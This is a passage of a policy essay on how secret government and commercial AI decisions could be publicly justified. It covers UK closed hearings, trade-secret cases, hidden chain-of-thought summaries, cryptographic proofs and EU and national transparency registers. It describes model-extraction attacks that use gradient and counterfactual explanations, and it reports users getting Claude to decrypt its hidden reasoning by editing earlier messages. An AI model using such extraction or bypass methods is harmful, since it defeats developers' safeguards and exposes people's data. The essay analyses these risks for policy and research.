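Courts have a similar problem when a government relies on secret evidence. Tomkins's *Justice and Security in the United Kingdom* describes three ways Britain handles it in civil cases. Under public interest immunity, the court excludes the secret material, so neither side can use it. The Investigatory Powers Tribunal holds its own secret hearings. Under a closed material procedure, the judge considers the secret material at a hearing that the other party and her lawyers can't attend. A special advocate, a lawyer with security clearance, represents her interests there but generally can't consult her after reading the material.

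Parliament extended the closed material procedure to ordinary civil claims in 2013, after the Supreme Court ruled that judges couldn't do so themselves. Ministers said the government had been paying to settle claims it might have won, because defending them would have revealed secrets.

A person in such a hearing may be entitled to know the gist of the case against them. In the leading decision, summarised in UKSC Blog's *Secretary of State for the Home Department v AF and others*, nine Law Lords held in 2009 that a terrorism suspect under a control order must learn enough about the allegations to give his lawyers effective instructions, though not every detail or all the evidence. The European Court of Human Rights had explained that a special advocate can't usefully do the job without that information, in a passage the High Court quotes in *Secretary of State for the Home Department v AS*.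 Suppose a secret witness says a suspect was in Cairo on 3 May. The suspect may have been in a hospital in Leeds that day, but his advocate won't find out unless the suspect knows that the date matters.

Amanat Ullah, a Pakistani, says that British forces captured him in Baghdad in 2004. The Americans then held him in Afghanistan without charge until 2014. He sued the British government, which settled in 2019 for a substantial sum without admitting liability. By then the US Treasury had listed his name as an alias of a commander in the militant group Lashkar-e-Tayyiba. Ullah says this is mistaken identity. His solicitors asked the National Crime Agency for permission to pay him the money, and the agency refused.

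In *Amanat Ullah, R (on the application of) v National Crime Agency* (2023), Mr Justice Jay of the High Court compared the refusal to freezing Ullah's assets and held that the gist rule applied, so Ullah was entitled to the gist of the case against him. Ullah knew so little about that case that he could offer only a general denial. Jay wrote that there is a "core irreducible minimum" of disclosure, though courts may weigh national security when deciding borderline questions about what it includes. Ullah still had no right to see the evidence or learn its sources.

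The gist rule would not have applied to Ullah's earlier claim for damages, because the courts have required it when the state acts against someone and severely restricts their rights. It is unclear whether a ration that affects ten million people would count as such a case. A law on public justification should therefore give Dessa an express right to the gist. The operator might tell Dessa's government that it cut the power partly because it expected sabotage on the line into Dessa, without revealing how it knew. Dessa's engineers could then reply that a second line was available.

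The UK Government's *Independent report on the operation of closed material procedure* (2022), written by Sir Duncan Ouseley, examined the new procedure's first five years. His terms of reference did not include whether the procedure should exist. He concluded that it had let courts deal with almost all the cases in which they used it, and that most would otherwise have collapsed or been settled. It sometimes helped the government's opponents, as when campaigners against arms sales to Saudi Arabia won in the Court of Appeal because the judges could consider closed material. A main purpose of the law was to let the government defend damages claims at a full trial, but the government had not done so in any of the cases he listed. He also found that the procedure made cases much longer, and that special advocates urgently needed more support staff, training and facilities.

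Courts seldom revoke permission to use closed material procedure. According to the UK Government's *Report on the use of closed material procedure* (2026), they made 16 declarations allowing it in the year to 24 June 2025 and revoked none. Ministers made 12 of the year's 13 new applications. In one case from Northern Ireland, the police applied for the procedure in January 2016 and the court dismissed the claims in the spring of 2025. At a similar pace, a court could examine the rationing rule or a past disaster in a closed hearing, but it would finish too late to examine the next day's ration.

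### The double black box

These substitutes all assume that someone inside the secret institution can explain the decision. Deeks (2025) argues in *The Double Black Box* that AI undermines this assumption. In a podcast about the book, also titled *The Double Black Box*, Rozenshtein, Deeks and Patja (2025) explain that the outer box is the traditional secrecy around national security. The inner box is the AI system, which even the officials who use it may not understand. Patel (2025) writes in *Peering into the ‘Double Black Box’ of National Security and AI* that security agencies are racing to adopt AI and do most of this work in classified settings.

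Under Lazar's proposal, a legislator might therefore enter the secure room, ask why a system flagged a particular building as a target, and learn only that it was 91 per cent confident. Her security clearance gives her access to classified information, but it doesn't help her understand how the system reached its conclusion. Academics, journalists and opponents can all look for faults in civilian systems. Secrecy excludes most of them, so a few cleared people have to do all the checking. They would need their own technical staff and the power to rerun the system with altered inputs.

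Some classified information doesn't need to be secret. Officials have a reason to classify too much, because they may lose their jobs for releasing a real secret but rarely suffer for classifying a harmless document. In 2004 Carol Haave, a senior security official at the US Defense Department, told Congress that perhaps half of all classification decisions went too far, though this figure was only an impression. An American appeals panel has ordered the release of further information from most of the documents it has ruled on, but people probably appeal the classifications that look weakest.

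Predictions of harm can also prove wrong. In 1971, Erwin Griswold argued on behalf of the US government that newspapers would endanger national security by publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. In 1989 he wrote that he had never seen any trace of a threat from their publication.

AI could make over-classification worse. American officials generally have to classify any text that repeats classified information. If the rationing model's inputs included one secret intelligence report among a thousand ordinary forecasts, a cautious official might classify the whole justification. If officials had to mark each paragraph separately, as American rules already require for classified documents, the operator could release the unclassified paragraphs.

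### Where the law stops

The EU's AI Act does not apply to systems marketed or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether the user is a public body or a private company. Because the use must be exclusive, the Act can apply if an army lends its targeting software to the police for use against ordinary crime. A government therefore could not exempt the rationing system just by moving it to the defence ministry, because the system would still be rationing power to households.

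The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law uses looser wording. It excludes national defence, and countries need not apply its transparency and oversight requirements to activities "related to" protecting their national security interests. A government could more easily argue that this phrase covers electricity rationing during a sabotage campaign. Security activities must still comply with international human rights law and respect democratic institutions.

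Neither text prevents a country from regulating its own secret systems. The four parliaments could require the operator to explain every security-related ration to their joint committee within a week, and to publish the explanation once the threat had passed.

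## Commercial secrecy

If the four parliaments order the operator to explain its rations, the operator may answer that the company that built the model owns it and forbids disclosure by contract. The company worries less about saboteurs than about a rival copying its work.

Under both American and EU law, a trade secret is information that is commercially valuable because other people don't know it, and that its holder takes reasonable steps to keep secret. The law forbids anyone to take the secret by theft, bribery or breach of confidence, but it allows a rival to reach the same result independently or to buy the product and take it apart. A patent gives stronger protection, but it lasts about twenty years and the inventor has to publish the invention. A trade secret lasts as long as the secrecy does, so a company that has to publish one loses it for good.

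Suppose the company spent 40 million euros on its forecasting model. A rival that could copy it for 1 million would undercut its price, and the next company might not invest in a better one. The law professor Mark Lemley argues that trade-secret law also encourages some sharing. Because a contract can protect the secret, the company can let the operator's engineers see how the system works.

Dessans, however, don't want to sell grid software. Rebecca Wexler, a legal scholar who studies secret software in criminal trials, argued in 2018 that courts should not let companies withhold trade secrets from defendants, who are rarely competitors and whom a judge can order to keep quiet. This argument works less well for a justification addressed to ten million people than for one defendant and her expert, because rivals can read the justification too.

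Much of the information Dessans need is not the company's secret. Officials chose the goal of protecting output, and a competitor would learn almost nothing useful from that goal, the size of the cuts, or the names of those who approved the system. The EU's trade-secrets directive allows laws that require disclosure in the public interest. Such a law could require the company to identify each item it wants to withhold and explain how a rival would profit from it.

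### A prison sentence and a teaching job

American courts have disagreed about what happens when a public body relies on a secret score. In 2013 prosecutors in Wisconsin charged Eric Loomis over a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to fleeing a police officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His pre-sentence report included scores from a program called COMPAS that rated him a high risk, and the judge mentioned them when sentencing him to six years in prison. The program's seller treated the weighting of the factors as a trade secret, so neither Loomis nor the judge could see how COMPAS had reached the scores.

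In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence of a defendant whose judge had considered risk scores from a program called COMPAS. It reasoned that Loomis could check the answers and public records that went into the scores, and that the judge had other grounds for the sentence. It also ordered that future reports carry written warnings, including that the company's secrecy prevents anyone from learning how the program weighs the factors, and that some studies have questioned whether it rates too many minority offenders as high risk. A judge who reads these warnings knows to be careful, but still can't tell from them whether a particular defendant's score is too high or by how much. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, complained that the court itself had struggled to understand COMPAS.

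Houston's school district used a program called EVAAS, from the software company SAS, to estimate how much each teacher had improved pupils' test results. Teachers could lose their jobs over low scores, but SAS kept the calculations secret. The teachers' expert got limited access under a confidentiality order and still couldn't reproduce the scores. The district had told teachers that it could not correct one score without rerunning the analysis for everybody, which would be expensive and might change other teachers' scores.

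In 2017 a federal judge ruled that the teachers could take their claim of unfair procedure to trial because they had no meaningful way to check their scores. He did not order SAS to reveal anything, and wrote that the proper remedy for such a policy is to "overturn the policy, while leaving the trade secrets intact". The district settled later that year and agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores they couldn't verify.

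Oddly, the teachers got more protection for their jobs than Loomis got for his liberty. This is partly because COMPAS was one consideration among several, while a poor EVAAS score could be the main ground for dismissal. But the courts also disagreed about what a person must be able to check. The Wisconsin court was satisfied with correct inputs, while the Houston judge wanted someone to be able to check the calculation. Neither decision binds courts nationwide, and the Houston case settled before a trial could test the ruling.

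The Houston approach seems better suited to a public justification requirement. It would let the company keep its secret, but the operator could not ration power with a model that nobody outside can check. The company would then have to choose between disclosing the secret and losing the customer.

### How an explanation can give away a model

The company has a stronger case when the explanation itself would let a rival rebuild the model. Take a simple score that adds up 1,000 features of an applicant, each multiplied by a weight, and then adds a constant:

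score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₀₀₀x₁₀₀₀ + b

A rival who can submit any application he likes can learn the whole formula in 1,001 queries. He first enters zero for every feature, and the answer is b. He then enters 1 for the first feature and zero for the rest, which gives w₁ + b, and does the same for each remaining feature. He needs all 1,001 queries because each answer gives him one equation and there are 1,001 unknowns.

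Now suppose each score comes with its gradient, a list of how fast the score changes as each feature changes. Some popular explanation methods are based on gradients. For this formula, the gradient is the list of weights, so one query gives the rival all 1,000 of them. He can then find b by subtracting the sum of the weighted features from the score.

This result comes from *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018), which also tested it on models that classify images. The simplest model classified handwritten digits from 784-pixel images, and copying it took one query with the gradient and 784 without. Copying a small neural network to 95 per cent accuracy took 10 queries with gradients and 1,000 without. For two larger networks, gradients reduced the number of queries only about tenfold. Some explanation tools average the gradients over slightly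 altered images to make the explanations easier to read, but this gave almost no protection against copying.

Few banks send customers a gradient, but counterfactual explanations can leak just as badly. Suppose a bank uses a secret linear rule with two features. It refuses an applicant with an income of 30,000 euros and debts of 10,000, and tells her that the nearest application it would have accepted has an income of 32,000 and debts of 9,000. The shortest way to a straight boundary meets it at a right angle. So the direction of the change, 2 up in income and 1 down in debt, gives the ratio of the weights, and the accepted application lies on the boundary:

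2 × 32 − 9 = 55

Suppose a bank approves anyone for whom twice their income minus their debts is at least 55,000 euros. One honest explanation can reveal this entire rule, but only if it gives the nearest application that the bank would have approved.

Later attacks extend this to more complicated models. Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK*, review 25 studies of attacks that use explanations, 13 of them on copying models. In one study, a copy agreed with the original about 93 per cent of the time after 1,000 queries that returned counterfactuals. More recent attacks recover certain decision trees exactly. But Oksuz and colleagues conclude that no type of explanation is always unsafe. One attack that worked well on tables of data failed on images, because the importance of a single pixel revealed too little. Switching explanations off doesn't always help, since an attacker can sometimes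 build them from the model's predictions.

The same review describes a danger to the people whose cases are explained. An attacker first submits made-up inputs to a service and studies how it explains them. If he then obtains another customer's report, which shows how much each fact moved her score, he can infer some of those facts. Publishing a detailed explanation of every loan refusal would therefore expose applicants as well as the bank.

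The operator's justification of a ration carries much less of this risk. Once a day, it would state a goal, some forecasts and the rejected plans, and a rival could not choose the inputs. Letting Dessa's government try out its own plans would reveal more about the model, so the operator might limit and log the queries. A few dozen queries would reveal little about a model with billions of weights. They could fully reveal a simple rule, but if that rule decides who freezes, it should already be public.

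### Summaries in place of the chain of thought

Developers of language models have more commercial reason to hide the chain of thought than any other explanation a model gives. A rival can train its own model on a stronger model's output, which is called distillation, and step-by-step reasoning is especially good training material.

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced o1, the company's first reasoning model, and announced that users would see only a model-written summary of its reasoning. OpenAI's reasons included competitive advantage, user experience and the wish to monitor reasoning that it had not trained to look presentable. It acknowledged that the decision had disadvantages. In *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, the software developer Willison took "competitive advantage" to mean stopping others from training on the reasoning. As someone who builds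 on such models, he was unhappy with the decision.

Companies now commonly hide their models' raw reasoning. *Hidden Thoughts Are Not Secret* (2026) notes that Google's Gemini also shows summaries instead of the raw text. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, customers who use its models through a programming interface can get either a summary written by a separate model or nothing, and nothing is the default on the newest models. Customers pay for the hidden text either way, and some models may refuse to repeat their reasoning in the answer if asked.

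Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains why the company has further restricted access to Claude's reasoning. Each conversation carries an encrypted copy of the reasoning, and people had found that they could get Claude to decrypt and print it by editing earlier messages. Anthropic now blocks such edits for new accounts on several models, and for all accounts on two. It says that models copied by distillation can have dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks, without the original's safeguards. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives the same warning. The danger may well be real, but the companies describing it would also lose customers to the copies, so a regulator should want evidence from someone else.

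Hiding a model's reasoning doesn't entirely prevent copying. *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* (2026) trained models to reconstruct detailed reasoning from only questions, answers and, optionally, summaries. Other models trained on these reconstructions became substantially better at reasoning. Hiding the reasoning also deprives honest readers of information. As a compromise, Ding, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation*, propose publishing the reasoning after removing the passages where the model talks to itself and reordering its intermediate conclusions. In their experiments, this consistently disrupted distillation. The edited version might suit a student checking a proof, but it suits an auditor less because the edit could remove exactly what the auditor needs, such as an aside about the Arvian minister's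 email.

An operator that rents its language model from a developer such as Anthropic does not currently receive a readable chain of thought, so it cannot publish one or show one to an auditor. It receives only an encrypted copy and a summary, which may omit the most important influence on the decision. A law could require the operator to keep the encrypted copies and the developer to decrypt them for an auditor on request.

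### Whether a state can make a company speak

In the United States, a company can also object that a duty to publish reasons violates its freedom of speech. The First Amendment limits laws that force people or companies to speak, as well as laws that silence them. Courts are fairly lenient when a state makes a business disclose plain facts about what it sells. Since a 1985 case about lawyers' advertising, they have usually required that the information be "purely factual and uncontroversial" and that the duty not be too burdensome. If a law makes a company speak on a contested question outside commerce, the state normally has to show that the law is narrowly designed to serve a compelling interest, a test few laws pass.

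*X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) concerned a California law that required large social media platforms to report to the state's attorney general twice a year on how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation. California said it was only asking for facts about a product, so that users could choose between platforms. X, formerly Twitter, replied that the law made it take positions on controversial subjects and would pressure it to remove lawful posts. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, agreed with X that the reports were not commercial speech and that this part of the law was probably unconstitutional. California settled in 2025 and gave up enforcing the reporting requirement, but the duty to publish terms of service survived.

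A newer dispute concerns AI training data. Since January 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers of generative AI to post a summary of their training datasets. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) quotes the twelve topics the summary must cover, which include the sources or owners of the data, its approximate size, and whether it contains personal information or copyrighted work. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, asked a federal court to block the law, arguing that California wanted to expose data the state considers biased and so influence the views xAI's models express.

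Judge Jesus Bernal refused xAI's request in March 2026. He considered the summaries commercial speech because they would help people decide which model to use or rely on. He found nothing in the law's wording about influencing a model's output, and traced the remark about bias to a labour federation that had supported the bill. Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator* reports that he also found xAI's trade secret claim too general. Datasets could qualify as trade secrets, but xAI had not shown how its own differed from its competitors'. OpenAI and Anthropic had already posted their summaries. Their example gives California only limited support, because a summary vague enough to reveal no secrets may also tell the public very little.

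xAI has another argument that may get stronger with better evidence. American law treats trade secrets as property, and the Constitution forbids the government to take property without paying for it. Mondaq points out that AB 2013 also covers systems that companies released before the law existed. In a 1984 case about pesticide data, the Supreme Court held that a company could not complain of a taking if it had handed over its data knowing that the government might publish it. Developers of older models had no such warning. A public justification law would be safer on this point if it applied only to future systems.

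California argued on appeal that the law serves "an important governmental interest" in transparency (Weld, 2026, *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*). Whitmer and Rashkovich (2026), in *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?*, compare the summary to a list of ingredients and reject xAI's claim that consumers don't care. They mention researchers who found images of child sexual abuse in a widely used dataset, but those researchers could examine the dataset itself, which AB 2013 doesn't require anyone to publish. According to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026), an illustrator might learn from a summary where and when a developer got its images, but not whether it used her drawings. The Ninth Circuit heard the appeal on 18 November 2026 and had not published a decision by 28 November.

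The same court recently blocked part of another Californian disclosure law temporarily. Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements* reports that the state can still require companies to report greenhouse gases from their own operations and the energy they buy, but not indirect emissions or the financial risks of climate change. This fits a distinction between facts about a company's own conduct and wider judgements, though a final ruling could draw the line elsewhere.

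If courts keep to that distinction, an American public justification requirement could probably make a private company publish its system's decisions, the data behind them and the rule the system applied. Lenders already have to give rejected applicants specific reasons. Making a company argue that output matters more than heating would be legally riskier, because that is a contested political opinion. Legislators could avoid this risk by asking the public body that chose the goal to defend it, since a government agency can't normally invoke the First Amendment against its own legislature.

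### Auditors who keep the secret

An auditor can examine a model in confidence and publish only the conclusions. The closed review that the CJEU ordered in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* follows the same idea, and courts have applied it to software. In 2021 a New Jersey appeals court let a murder defendant's experts inspect the source code of TrueAllele, a DNA-matching program, on condition that they kept it confidential. The failure of the teachers' expert in Houston suggests that an auditor needs the data and permission to run the system, as well as the code.

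An audit's scope can matter as much as its access to the code. Researchers at Northeastern University examined the code of pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants with computer games, and published their findings in 2021. They confirmed that the company tested its models for discrimination using a standard measure, as it claimed. They did not examine whether the games identified people who would be good at the job.

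Pymetrics helped fund that study, and an auditor who depends on a client's money has a reason to judge that client favourably. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat, where the environmental regulator normally let factories choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. For a random half of the factories in the experiment, the regulator instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories cut their pollution. The four governments could pay for audits of the rationing system in the same way.

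### Proving that a secret rule was applied

"Accountable Algorithms" (2017), by Joshua Kroll and six co-authors, proposed that a decision-maker could prove some things publicly without revealing its decision rule. The scheme uses two cryptographic tools. A commitment works like a sealed envelope whose contents the sender can't change later. A zero-knowledge proof lets someone verify that a statement is true without learning anything else.

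The second tool sounds impossible, but a familiar puzzle shows how it can work. You want to convince a colour-blind friend that two balls have different colours, without saying which is red. She holds them behind her back, swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again, and you tell her whether she swapped them. If the balls were identical you could only guess, and would be right half the time. After 40 correct answers in a row, the chance that you were guessing is about one in a trillion:

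0.5⁴⁰ ≈ 0.000000000001

She is now sure that the colours differ and still does not know which ball is red. Proofs about computer programs use much more mathematics but also rely on checks that a cheat would almost certainly fail.

The operator could apply the scheme like this:

1. Before winter, it writes the rationing rule as a program and adds a long random number. A standard function turns the two into a short code, like a fingerprint, which the operator publishes. Nobody can work out the rule from the fingerprint, and the operator can't find another rule that has the same one. Without the random number, a rival could test guesses at the rule until one matched.
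2. Each evening, the operator publishes a fingerprint of the forecasts and other files the program will read, made in the same way.
3. It runs the program and publishes the ration, with a zero-knowledge proof that the committed rule produces this ration from the committed files.
4. Anyone can check the proof with free software. If the operator has used a different rule, or quietly added half a gigawatt to Dessa's cut, the check fails.
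5. If Dessa goes to court, the judge can order the operator to produce the rule, the files and the random numbers in a closed hearing. The judge recomputes the fingerprints to make sure these are the originals.

The operator must be limited to one published fingerprint for the rule at a time, in a register it doesn't control. Otherwise it could commit to twenty rules and later use whichever suited it.

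Kroll and his colleagues also dealt with random choices, such as the lottery for American immigrant visas. The organiser commits to a secret number, outsiders then supply another, and the program combines the two to make the draw, so neither side can steer the result. The operator could choose its nightly patrol this way and prove the next morning that no commander had interfered.

These proofs take little computation for a short formula but a lot for a large language model. In 2024 Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang reported that their zkLLM system could prove one run of a model with 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) in under 15 minutes. The run itself takes seconds. The proof was smaller than 200 kilobytes, so checking it is easy. A 2025 system called zkGPT produced a proof in less than 25 seconds, but for GPT-2, a much smaller model from 2019. The methods are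 improving, so these figures may already be too high.

If proving time grew in proportion to model size, zkLLM would need about 19 hours for a model with a trillion parameters. The operator could still set the ration by midnight and publish the proof the following evening. But if a system made a million decisions a day, proving each day's decisions would take 250,000 hours of computing even with the 13-billion-parameter model, and more than 10,000 machines would have to run day and night to keep up. A regulator could instead pick 100 decisions at random after the operator had committed to all of them. Proving those would take about 25 hours on one machine.

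Special chips can run a program in a protected area and sign a statement of what they ran, which slows the model down only a little. The public then has to trust the chip and its manufacturer. In 2025, researchers showed that someone with physical access to such machines, which the operator has because it owns them, could forge these statements using equipment costing less than 1,000 dollars.

A valid proof shows that the operator didn't change the forecasts after committing to them, but not that the forecasts were true. An auditor can later find the minister's email if it was among the committed files, but if he telephoned an engineer who altered a forecast before it was committed, the proof will still be valid. The proof can also be valid when the reasons a language model gives are unfaithful, because it shows only that the model produced that text.

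The proof also can't show that the rule was good. The operator could prove every night that it had minimised lost output as promised, and four million Dessans would be just as cold. Kroll and his colleagues recognised that a program can follow its rule perfectly and still be unjust, and suggested proving further properties, such as that a rule ignores an applicant's race. But someone must first decide which properties matter.

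## Public records of automated decisions

Cryptographic proofs like these are still rare outside research, but online platforms already publish written reasons in enormous numbers. Since September 2023, the largest platforms in the European Union have had to file their reasons in a public database whenever they remove or restrict something a user posted. Most other platforms have had to do the same since February 2024. The law behind this requirement comes closer than any other to requiring public reasons for every decision, so the database is probably the best evidence of what such a duty would produce.

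### From a removed video to a database entry

Under Article 17 of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022), a platform that removes content, makes it harder to find, suspends an account or stops a payment must send the user a "clear and specific" statement of reasons. Article 24(5) requires the platform to submit that statement to the European Commission's database as well, and neither article exempts minor decisions.

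Suppose a baker in Ghent posts a video in which she pours brandy over a cake and sets it alight. The baker is invented, but the procedure follows the Act and the European Commission's *General FAQ*:

1. The platform's software classifies the video as a dangerous activity and removes it. No employee watches it.
2. The platform tells the baker what it removed, where and for how long, which facts it relied on, whether it used automation, which rule she broke and why, and how she can challenge the decision.
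3. The platform deletes any personal data and sends the rest to the Commission, which accepts up to 100 statements in one submission.
4. The next day, anyone can search for the entry. It shows the platform's name, the type of restriction, the dates, the rule and the degree of automation.
5. After 180 days the entry disappears from the search page but stays in daily files that anyone can download. After 540 days the Commission moves those files to an internal archive.

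The public entry doesn't include the video, so a reader can't judge whether the cake was dangerous. It also leaves out instructions for appealing, which the Commission considers relevant only to the baker. The public can therefore see everyone's cases but check almost none of them, and the baker can check only her own.

On 2 September 2026, the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* listed 3.8 billion statements from 367 platforms over the previous 180 days, or about 21 million a day. Software had made 43 per cent of the decisions without human involvement. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) reports that the database listed more than 4.7 billion statements by 16 November, probably for a similar period.

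Many of these decisions are trivial. *Automated Transparency* (Kaushal, van de Kerkhof and colleagues, 2024) analysed the 131 million statements that platforms filed over ten days in November 2023. Google Shopping filed more than half of them, and about 37 per cent of its statements, or roughly a fifth of the total, concerned promotional text on a product picture.

### Reasons that explain very little

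Kaushal and colleagues found that 99.8 per cent of the statements cited the platform's own terms instead of a law. Terms are easier to cite because laws differ between countries, but a reader may learn almost nothing from the citation. Facebook, for example, always cited the same section when it relied on its terms. The database also has a mandatory field for the facts of the case, with room for thousands of characters. Google Shopping pasted the same paragraph into it 99.5 per cent of the time, and TikTok mostly entered one sentence to the effect that it had acted on its own initiative. AliExpress was more specific, telling one seller that he had selected the wrong brand name, for instance, but it wrote most of its explanations in Chinese.

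The grid operator could fill in the same form for Dessa. It would enter a cut of 6 gigawatts, cite section 3.2 of the rationing rules, tick "fully automated", and state that the system had acted to balance the grid. Every entry would be true, but Dessans would still not know why they had lost more power than anyone else.

The form itself may be part of the problem. *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (Ranucci, Leijten and Graus, 2026) criticizes it for making platforms choose one of seventeen overlapping categories. One category, "other violation of provider's terms and conditions", has subcategories such as nudity and age restrictions that also fit more specific categories. Anything a platform bans also violates its terms, so this category is always a correct answer, and in September 2026 it was the most common one.

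Ranucci and colleagues also had a language model sort passages from 447 policy documents into the categories, and found considerable overlap there too. But a human reader agreed with only about 30 per cent of the model's specific labels in a test sample, so the overlap in the official list is better evidence.

Brandes, an independent researcher, examined 25 recent statements from 25 platforms. A language model coded them and Brandes checked the results. Eighteen of them, or 24 on a stricter reading, had no free text explaining why the item broke the rule. One platform had entered "VIDE", French for "empty", in the mandatory field for facts. Another admitted that it didn't know a date and had copied one in so that it could upload the statement.

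Software can check that a field is filled in, but it has more trouble recognising a useless answer and can't detect a lie from the record alone. Brandes wrote a fictional record of a split decision, then falsified it to make the decision look unanimous. The false version passed all four automatic checks Brandes had designed. To detect the change, a reader would have needed a log that the decision-maker didn't write.

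The statements platforms send to users could be more informative than the public entries. But the German campaign group GFF alleges in a complaint about YouTube that users often can't find out why the platform suspended their account or removed their post, even when they ask.

### What researchers could and could not learn

Even poor entries can reveal patterns when there are enough of them. *Trading nuance for scale?* (Papaevangelou and Votta, 2025) analysed 439 million statements from eight social media platforms and found that 99 per cent of decisions applied uniformly across the EU or the wider European Economic Area. Automated decisions were faster and more often uniform. Uniformity matters because laws and languages differ between countries, but platforms don't have to report the language of the content, so the database can't show whether automation works worse in, say, Maltese.

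*Content Moderation on Social Media in the EU* (Drolsbach and Pröllochs, 2023) found that TikTok took nearly 350 times as many moderation actions per user as X. TikTok may remove too much, X may remove too little, or their users may post different things. Researchers would need to see the posts to know which explanation is right. The Act gives them a separate way to get such data, but Ranucci and colleagues describe it as unreliable so far.

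Researchers can also use the database to catch platforms contradicting themselves. In *The DSA Transparency Database*, Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2023) compared the statements with platforms' published reports on their overall moderation. They found that platforms formally complied but left out many optional details, and that the two sources often disagreed. According to *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025), for example, Facebook and Instagram described extensive fully automated moderation in their reports but recorded none in the database. Such a discrepancy shows that at least one account is wrong, but not which one.

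X has had the most such problems. *When Transparency Falls Short* (Tessa, Shahi and colleagues, 2026) found that in 2024 X still described 99 per cent of its decisions as purely manual while reporting no delay between a post and its removal. X mostly removed synthetic media such as deepfakes, which people can hardly spot instantly at scale. The Commission had already opened formal proceedings against X in December 2023, partly over its lack of transparency.

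Tessa and colleagues tried to use the database to find out whether platforms had moderated differently around the European Parliament elections of June 2024. They analysed 1.58 billion statements from eight platforms and found no meaningful change, although platforms had told regulators about special election measures. The platforms may have done little, their measures may not have led to removals, or vague entries may have hidden the measures. Four of the eight platforms never filled in any of the optional fields. Average use of one particularly vague category had fallen only from 43 to 41 per cent since the database began.

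More specific entries could help researchers explain peaks in removals. On 11 September 2024, LinkedIn removed an unusual number of comments and labelled them as harmful to civic discourse or elections. The researchers could see that the comments dated from mid-July and could connect the removals to election misinformation. They could not explain most of the other peaks they examined, because the platforms had used general labels.

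The entries are also sometimes late. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, studied the second half of 2025, after the Commission standardised the platforms' reports. X filed almost nothing for the first 56 days, and its median delay over the six months was 31 days. TikTok filed nothing on 36 days. A month's delay may not matter for research, but in the electricity case Dessans would learn the reasons for a January ration in February.

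According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), platforms reversed almost 50 million decisions in the Act's first two years, restoring many users' posts and accounts. These reversals are better evidence that the right to complain is useful than that the database is, because users complain on the basis of what the platform told them, and the public entry doesn't include the route of appeal.

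The proposed fixes are fairly modest. Tessa and colleagues want the Commission to reject implausible entries automatically and require a few important fields, especially where elections are at stake. Ranucci and colleagues want different forms for different services, since a shop and an encyclopedia enforce different rules. A public justification requirement could adopt both ideas. If it covered fewer decisions, it could also set a higher standard for each entry, because a regulator who receives one justification a day from the grid operator has time to read it and send it back if it is inadequate.

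### Registers of government systems

Most governments that publish anything about their automated decisions describe the system but don't give reasons for each decision. This is close to what Lazar recommends, provided the descriptions are complete and someone can ask questions about them.

Since 2020, Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making has required federal departments to assess a system before they use it to make or support decisions about people, and to publish the result. Officials answer a questionnaire about the system's purpose, data and likely effects. Their answers determine the system's score and which of four impact levels it receives.

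| Level | Score | Expected effects | Final decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Up to 25% | Little or none, brief and reversible | The system may make it |
| II | 26–50% | Moderate, short-term and probably reversible | The system may make it |
| III | 51–75% | High, ongoing and hard to reverse | A human must make it |
| IV | 76–100% | Very high, perpetual and irreversible | A human must make it |

Higher levels also require more outside review and fuller explanations. Dessa's ration would probably reach level III, so a Canadian department could not let the switches carry it out without a human signature. But a department that adopts at least four-fifths of the listed safeguards has its score reduced by 15 per cent. That reduction would move a system that scores 58 per cent from level III to level II, where the department no longer needs a human decision-maker.

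The directive also depends on departments recognising that it applies to them. Canada's immigration department has not treated Chinook, a tool that helps officers process visa applications in bulk, as an automated decision system, because officers make the decisions. In April 2024, when the official portal held fewer than 20 assessments, researchers led by Joanna Redden at Western University published a list of 303 automated tools in Canadian government. Some of these tools didn't need an assessment, because they were older than the directive or made no decisions about people, but the portal was clearly a poor guide to how much automation the government used. In November 2025 the government added a broader register with more than 400 AI systems.

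Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard is a template for describing an algorithmic tool, including who owns it, how it influences decisions, what data it uses and how people can appeal. It covers tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public or that deal with the public directly. The government made the standard compulsory for central departments in February 2024, through policy rather than statute. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee reported that the register held 33 records by January 2025 and thought progress too slow. More records have been added since then.

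Departments may leave information out of the register if it would help people commit fraud or endanger security, which affects some of the systems the public has most reason to ask about. In December 2024 a campaign group, the Public Law Project, obtained an internal fairness analysis of a program that flagged welfare claims for possible fraud, through a freedom-of-information request and not from the register. The analysis had found significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality.

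The Dutch government opened its algorithm register in December 2022, after a scandal in which the tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. The authority's risk model used nationality as a factor. The register passed 1,000 entries in 2025, far more than Britain's or Canada's, partly because municipalities contribute to it. It is still incomplete. In 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit found 433 AI systems in use or on trial in central government, and only 5 per cent of them were in the register.

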